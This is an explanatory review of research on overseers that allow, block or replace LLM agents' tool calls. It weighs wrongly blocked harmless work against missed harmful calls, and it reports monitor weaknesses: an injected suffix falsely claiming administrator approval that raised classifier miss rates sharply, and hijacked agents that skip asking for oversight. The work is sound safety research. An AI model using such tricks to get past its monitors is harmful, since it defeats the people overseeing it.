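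Anand and colleagues' overseer goes further and suggests a specific call that it would allow. In one task, a user asks for a business-class seat that the travel rules forbid. An overseer that offered no alternative blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, and in five of those the agent never booked a flight. Anand and colleagues' overseer suggests the same booking in economy class.

They also built a version that sets the probability of forbidden tool names to zero while the model is writing its proposal, so the model has to continue with something else. For those calls, a blocked event doesn't happen, as in the classical theory, and the agent doesn't need to retry. The method needs access to the model's word-by-word probabilities. It also handles each argument of a call separately, so the agent can still propose a forbidden combination of arguments and receive an ordinary refusal.

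## How do tested overseers trade refusals against usefulness?

A policy computed from a model makes no mistakes about which sequences the model forbids. Most overseers in use must also make judgments that no such model covers, such as whether an email contains private data, and they sometimes get these wrong. For a given overseer, letting fewer harmful actions through usually means blocking more harmless ones.

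### How errors accumulate

Even a small error rate can make at least one wrong block likely over a long run. Suppose an overseer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent. In a run of 200 harmless calls, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To lower that chance to 5%, the overseer could wrongly block only about one harmless call in 3,900.

Misses accumulate in the same way. If each harmful call has a 10% chance of getting past the overseer, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 41%. An agent can often work around a mistaken block, but a single missed call may do irreversible harm.

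Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* gives a formula for runs that mix harmless and harmful proposals. If a share *q* of the proposals is harmful and the overseer misses a share *β* of those, the chance of harm in a run of *H* proposals is 1 − (1 − *qβ*)ᴴ. With 200 proposals and a 10% miss rate, harm occurs in about 2% of runs if one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and in about 18% if one in 100 is. If an injected instruction makes half the proposals harmful, harm is almost certain. The miss rate is the same in all three cases, so it is a poor measure of a run's safety on its own.

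Real errors are rarely independent. A classifier that misjudges one kind of call will probably misjudge it every time. Fewer runs then contain an error than if errors were independent, but an agent that meets one can't get past it by retrying, as with the flight lookups that one overseer blocked 50 times in a row.

### Gates with a limit on expected risk

Ray studies gates, overseers that allow or block each call before it takes effect. Some rules concern facts that a program can check, such as how much money the agent has sent to one recipient today. If only the agent's own calls can break these rules, a gate can stop every violation without ever blocking an agent that follows them.

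Other rules depend on a judgement, so with the same evidence, missing fewer harmful actions can mean blocking more safe ones. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. For any given miss rate, the gate wrongly blocks the fewest safe actions if it blocks those for which the evidence would be sufficiently more likely if the action were harmful than if it were safe. No combination of classifiers that uses the same evidence can do better. Additional evidence can reduce wrong blocks and, if the gate uses it optimally, never increases them.

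Some classifiers can't use the evidence they have. In one of Ray's tests, models scored 123 pairs of calls that were identical except that one call's instruction came from the user and the other's came from a tool's output. A model with 0.5 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score no more often than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56% of pairs, and one with 7 billion in 97%.

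Over a whole run, the best gate also depends on what the agent does after a block. If the designer has a finite model of that behaviour, Ray shows that a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, gives the lowest cost for any limit on expected risk. Each further reduction in risk of the same size adds at least as much cost as the one before. The best gate needs at most two fixed policies. If it needs both, it picks one at random at the start of each run.

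In Ray's small two-step example with a 5% risk limit, a gate that uses the full history has an expected cost of 0.55. The expected cost is 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with the same cutoff at every step. Ray's gate has only imperfect scores, so earlier steps can provide additional evidence. Memory gives no advantage in Gu and Zhu's retry model because the overseer always observes the exact state.

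### Why a certified gate may block everything

Designers rarely know an overseer's true error rates, so Ray uses conformal calibration, which sets the cutoff from a sample of harmful examples. This keeps the expected share of harmful runs below a limit *δ*, provided future harmful proposals resemble the sample. In the simplest version, a run of *H* steps requires a miss rate of at most *δ*/*H* per step. Blocking everything always satisfies the guarantee, and sometimes the method yields no cutoff that allows more.

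Ray tested 23 classifiers on short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The instructions were 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. With a 5% limit on missed attack goals, every classifier blocked everything at its calibrated cutoff. With a 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the attack goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

The small sample probably explains much of this. In the standard form of the method, *n* harmful examples can't certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1), even if the classifier catches all of them. Each calibration used half of the 35 attack goals, and 17 or 18 examples are too few to certify a 5% miss rate. At 10%, the cutoff had to catch every example, including the hardest.

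Long runs need far more data. With a 5% limit on a run of 200 steps, the limit per step is 0.025%, and calibrating to that limit takes at least 3,999 harmful examples. Ray points out that calibrating on whole runs takes far fewer examples because the limit isn't divided by the number of steps.

An attacker can also make future proposals unlike the sample. Ray added a 16-token suffix to the attack goals, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With a fixed cutoff, the suffix raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 classifiers tested. If an attack can raise the miss rate by *η* at each of *H* steps, the guaranteed limit rises from *δ* to *δ* + *Hη*. Over ten steps, an increase of one percentage point per step raises a 5% limit to 15%.

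### Testing with the overseer switched on

Recordings of agents running without an overseer aren't enough to predict how many calls an overseer will have to block. Suppose two agents behave identically when nothing stops them, and both begin with a harmful call. When an overseer blocks that call, one agent stops and the other proposes a different harmful call. The overseer then has to block more calls to keep the second agent safe.

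Ray therefore ran an agent with 7 billion parameters on AgentDojo with and without overseers, 949 times in each condition:

| Overseer | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter overseer, which used the smaller model, prevented 41 attacks but also reduced the number of completed tasks by about 70. The 78% counts all blocked calls, including those it was right to block. The other overseer hardly reduced the number of completed tasks, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance.

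In ordinary use, the overseer would probably reduce usefulness more for each attack it stops. AgentDojo is built around attacks, which are much rarer elsewhere, but the overseer would still block harmless calls. On the other hand, this agent failed three quarters of its tasks even without an overseer, and a more capable agent might find more ways to complete a task after a call is blocked.

In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, some attacks succeeded only when an overseer was active, 5 with the stricter one and 22 with the other. Ray concludes that blocks changed what the agent did next. Some of these cases could be ordinary variation between runs, if the agent's output was partly random.

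### When the environment is the source of risk

In Ray's gates, risk comes from the overseer's errors, whereas *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* studies risk from the environment, such as a message that sometimes fails to arrive. The designer sets a requirement, for example that the probability of harm be at most 5%. The overseer's policy on which actions to allow must meet this requirement whichever allowed actions the agent chooses, and whatever an opponent does with the parts of the environment that have no known probabilities. Among the policies that do, the method looks for the one with the lowest total penalty for ruling out actions.

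A limit of this kind can produce several maximal policies even when the overseer sees everything. Suppose an agent handles one refund request, which is equally likely to arrive by email or by chat. Paying immediately carries an 8% chance of paying a fraudster in either channel, and the overall limit is 5%. The overseer can allow immediate payment for only one channel, either email or chat, with a total risk of 4%. Allowing both raises the risk to 8%, which exceeds the limit.

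The union argument fails here because the limit applies to all possible runs together, so whether a sequence of events is acceptable depends on what else the policy allows. But with a hard guarantee, the rules classify each sequence separately.

An overseer can use up the remaining risk by randomising. If it allows immediate payment for every email request and a random quarter of chat requests, the risk is exactly 5%. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues prove that randomised policies can be strictly more permissive than fixed ones in this sense. But there may be no most permissive randomised policy. Suppose an agent can rerun a test or report, and must eventually report with probability 1. Blocking each rerun with a fixed probability above zero meets this requirement, however small the probability, but never blocking reruns does not. The overseer can always choose a smaller probability, so every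 policy that meets the requirement can be made more permissive.

Finding the lowest penalty is NP-hard. The proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit, which resembles deciding which risky actions to allow under a risk limit. In practice, the solver produces a series of increasingly permissive policies that all meet the requirement, so a designer who runs out of time can use the latest one.

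### Rules tested against a script

Other overseers enforce explicit rules. AgentSpec checks each action against rules written by a developer or user, and Progent restricts which tools an agent may use for a given task. These systems don't make random errors, but they can miss anything their rules don't cover. They also can't make the agent act. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that a gate of this type can prevent a wrong booking but can't force a right one, so the remaining failures are omissions.

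Gu and Zhu compared their rule-based overseer with a classifier and with no overseer, on the agent that releases software. A script simulated the agent. It usually proposed the correct next step, but it had a 15% probability of proposing a legitimate step too early. An injected instruction could also make it propose an immediate rollout, with a probability that Gu and Zhu varied from 0 to 50%. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting.

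The simulated classifier missed either 10% or 30% of the injected proposals and never blocked anything else. Even without injections, about 15% of episodes under the classifier ended in an unauthorised rollout, because the script sometimes tried to start one before asking for a review. The rule-based overseer refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per episode, but the script still completed every task, and there were no unauthorised rollouts at any setting.

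The result of zero didn't need a simulation, because a rollout can't start without an approval. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to classifiers, since Gu and Zhu assumed that theirs could never catch a premature rollout that no attacker had requested.

The 1.5 refusals per episode are less of a burden than they may seem, because each concerned a step that wasn't possible yet, and most of these steps would have failed at the tool anyway. But the script moved on after a refusal, whereas a language model might repeat the call or give up. Gu and Zhu didn't test a real language model, so the perfect completion rate is weak evidence of how an agent built on one would perform.

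### Replacing an unsafe action

Blocking an action isn't always safe. If an agent is driving a car towards an obstacle, refusing its steering command can cause a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built an overseer called ReGuard that replaces an unsafe action with a safer one.

ReGuard estimates how close the agent would come to failure if it did everything possible to stay safe from now on. It replaces any proposed action that would make failure unavoidable and allows the rest. This resembles the procedure that removes every state from which uncontrollable events can lead to a forbidden one. But ReGuard learns its estimate by trial and error in a simulator, so it doesn't guarantee safety.

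Pandya and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters for this purpose. They first let it steer a simulated car by itself, using only a text description of the scene, and compared it with other ways of steering:

| What steers the car | Reaches the goal | Crashes or leaves the road |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| A model trained on another model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
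| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A version of ReGuard that knows the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |

They then used ReGuard to oversee three other agents and compared it with a classifier that stops the car when it predicts a crash. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation, which a real car can't do. Only ReGuard helped the agents reach the goal more often, and it did so for all three.

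Adding a good recovery policy to the classifier barely helped, because the classifier predicted only one step ahead and often intervened when a crash was already unavoidable. A replacement action is therefore useful only if the overseer recognises danger early enough. ReGuard also missed many dangerous actions. It identified as unsafe only 56% of the actions that its own recovery could not make up for, so it overestimates its ability to rescue the car later.

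The other tests are closer to office work. In a simulated shop, the agent had to bring a full cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, and so did GPT-4o without special training. Three smaller models succeeded with four or five each. One of them removed cheap items early and reached the checkout with $118.98 worth of items still in the cart. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems reliably.

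In the last test, ReGuard could only give advice to a simulated driver. It intervened in 62% of steps and raised the share of successful trips from 45% to 64%. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26% to 42%. (ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, so this tests how well it persuades, not how well it steers.)

According to Ray's theory, letting a gate replace actions doesn't allow it to enforce any additional rules, but it can make the agent more useful, as long as each replacement also follows the rules.

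### Letting the agent ask

An overseer can also leave some decisions to a person, but then something has to decide when to involve that person. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) give this choice to the agent. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can correct or stop an action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to study what would lead an agent to ask voluntarily.

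According to the summary of *The Oversight Game* for the ICML 2026 conference, a human who receives too many questions stops giving useful answers.

Under the main theorem, if an agent benefits from switching from asking to acting in one situation, the switch can't make the human worse off. This requires that a single shared function tracks how each side's choices affect its own results, and that the human gains nothing extra from being asked. In the version that Overman and Bayati tested, both sides receive the same reward, so the conclusion is immediate. The difficult part is giving a real agent that reward, which the theorem assumes it already has.

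A second theorem shows that when the two sides avoid every unsafe action with the smallest total penalty for questions and oversight, neither can lower that penalty by changing only its own behaviour while keeping the run safe. A third shows that if each correction reduces performance by at most *ε*, the total loss is at most *ε*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With *γ* = 0.99, this limit is 100 times *ε*.

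The main experiment used 144 scenarios in which a request left something important unspecified, such as which guests should get access to a smart lock. Two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

If the two sides' lapses are independent, about 99.2% of risky steps receive oversight. A task with three risky steps would have at least one without oversight about 2.4% of the time. That is a good result for a voluntary system, but it does not guarantee oversight.

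Real people may be much less attentive. If they were no better at catching mistakes than the paid testers in Anthropic's test of Claude Code, they would approve most of an agent's dangerous actions even if it always asked. People who receive fewer routine questions than those testers might do better. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

The strongest reason to let the agent ask is that it may know things the overseer doesn't. For example, a cooperative agent that knows it guessed the name "job abc123" can ask before it cancels the job. But a hijacked agent has no reason to ask, so this approach can only supplement an overseer that blocks actions whether or not the agent consents.

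### Hard guarantees or risk limits?

Hard guarantees are most valuable when harm is irreversible and an attacker can influence the agent. A risk limit is an average over expected conditions, and an attacker can create unexpected ones. A hard guarantee doesn't depend on which conditions were expected.

Such guarantees don't cover the content of actions, though, because assessing it requires judgement. Ray proves that if harmful emails can receive any score that harmless ones receive, a gate that relies on the scores can catch every harmful email only by blocking all email. In that case, a company that wants its agent to send any email has to accept some risk.

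A guarantee can also block useful work when harm is unlikely. Without a publishing step, every safe policy for the release system refuses all rollouts. Yet with the illustrative rates that Gu and Zhu use elsewhere in their paper, an incident interrupts only about 2% of rollouts. A 2% risk limit would let the agent release software.

With a 2% risk per release, the chance of at least one incident during a rollout reaches about 63% over 50 releases, and the designer also has to trust the 2% estimate. Adding the publishing step avoids having to choose between a strict ban and a risk limit, and is better than either where such a change is possible.

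Many systems can combine fixed rules for the order and number of actions with a classifier for their content. If both must approve each action, the guarantee still holds, but the classifier may wrongly block the only remaining way to finish the task. A designer can solve this by letting a person overrule the classifier but not the rules. A wrong block then interrupts the task instead of ending it. If a run makes 200 harmless calls and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them, there would be about two interruptions per run.
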